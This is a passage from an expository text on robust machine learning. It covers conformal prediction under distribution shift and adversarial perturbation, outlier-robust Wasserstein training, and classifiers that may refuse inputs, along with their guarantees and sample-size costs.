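| 0.1 | 9% | 78.8% | 5.35 |
| 0 | 10% | 80% | infinite |

The small shift widens the interval by a fixed 2δ and has no breakdown point. The arbitrary share breaks the guarantee once ε reaches α. With α = 0.1, for example, no finite cutoff can cover 90% of examples when 10% can have scores of any size.

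Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They added random noise to every test image and changed 1% to 5% of the labels. Ordinary prediction sets lost coverage as the changes grew, while the corrected sets kept it. A method based on chi-squared balls also kept its coverage, but its sets were considerably larger on the digits. The researchers had to choose its radius by trial and error, because it was unclear whether any chi-squared ball contained the altered images.

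The new method has a similar weakness. It needs a limit on how fast the score can change as the image changes. The provable limit was too loose to be useful, so the researchers used a smaller value that worked in their experiments. They also tried many combinations of δ and ε on wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. The combination that gave the smallest sets with 90% coverage produced sets of about 7 of the 182 possible classes. Finding that combination required labelled photographs from the new places, which a developer may not have in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of correction to plan safely in environments that differ from the training data.

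Other work limits the adversary to small changes but lets it choose the worst one for each input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) shows that changes too small to see can drastically reduce the coverage of ordinary prediction sets. The usual defence adds random noise to mask the change, as some certificates for training data do.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy of each input, whereas earlier methods needed about 100 or more. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the adversary can move an input by up to c, coverage is at least

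Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) − c/σ).

With a 90% coverage target and c equal to half of σ, the guaranteed coverage falls to 78%. Calibrating for 96.3% coverage restores the 90% guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the adversary alters every input by up to c, but it no longer applies if even one input changes by more than c.

Training data can also contain both small errors and outliers, and outliers distort the Wasserstein distance. If 1% of the data moves by 1,000, the distance is 10. A ball large enough to include the clean distribution would let the adversary move every point by 10. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2021) proposed a distance that first discards a fraction ε of the probability and measures what remains.

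*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) uses this distance to train models in a way that discounts suspect data. The method minimizes the worst-case loss over every distribution that could be the clean one, given a corrupted fraction ε and small errors with a Wasserstein distance of up to ρ.

For data with d coordinates and variance at most 1 in every direction, the resulting model's expected loss on clean data exceeds the lowest possible by at most order

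K(ρ + √(dε)),

where K is how fast the best model's loss can change as an input moves. With 100 coordinates and 1% contamination, √(dε) is 1. If the clean data have tails as thin as a normal distribution's, ε√(d + log(1/ε)) replaces it, and the figure falls to 0.1. Ordinary Wasserstein methods have no such bound, and in some simple regression problems outliers can make their excess loss infinite.

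### Refusing to answer

All these bounds assume that the system must answer every input. Goldwasser and colleagues let a classifier refuse some inputs, and their guarantee holds even if every input in deployment is adversarial.

Suppose the clean distribution is P and the inputs in use come from any other distribution Q. The guarantee is that, with high probability,

(share of Q that the classifier mislabels) + (share of P that it refuses) ≤ e.

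Refusing everything would make the first term zero but the second 100%. The classifier may refuse most of Q, as it should if Q contains only attacks. Its refusal rate on Q is at most its refusal rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If a share ε of the inputs is hostile, the error rate therefore stays below e for any ε, and the refusal rate is at most e + ε. Hostile inputs cause refusals instead of errors, which makes the classifier less useful, just as contamination makes prediction sets less useful when they become too large.

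Suppose a classifier may refuse to label an input, and the correct label is positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it. The positive training examples run from 10 to 20, and the nearest negative ones are at 8 and 23, so the interval must start between 8 and 10 and end between 20 and 23. A classifier that refuses inputs in those two gaps never makes a mistake, even if an adversary chooses every input. It also refuses few clean inputs, since no training example fell in the gaps.

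For more general classes of rules, their algorithm needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from use:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with the classifier on almost all training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree, then repeat until no such rule remains.

The true rule is a candidate in the second step because it agrees with a well-trained classifier on the training data. If the classifier were wrong on many of the new inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there and the search would continue, so few errors can remain when the search ends.

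This requires a larger sample than ordinary learning. For a class of VC dimension d and n examples of each kind, e is of order √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. In ordinary learning, it is of order d/n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a target of 5% for straight lines requires about 1,200 examples instead of 60, and a target of 0.1% requires about 3 million instead of 3,000.

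The guarantee also assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors and that the correct labels do not change between training and use. If the best rule has error rate η, no method can guarantee that the sum of the error and refusal rates is below order √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

In experiments with handwritten letters, an adversary filled the test set with copies of images that the classifier got wrong. A simple version of the method refused most of them. When training used only lower-case letters and the test set also contained capitals, it refused mostly capitals.

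Repeated attacks are easier to catch than a single hostile input because they form a visible cluster in the batch. The guarantee also permits a small error rate, e. If one query in 100,000 is hostile, e must be below 0.001% before the guarantee rules out the possibility that every hostile query succeeds. An error rate that low would require about 30 billion examples, even for straight lines.
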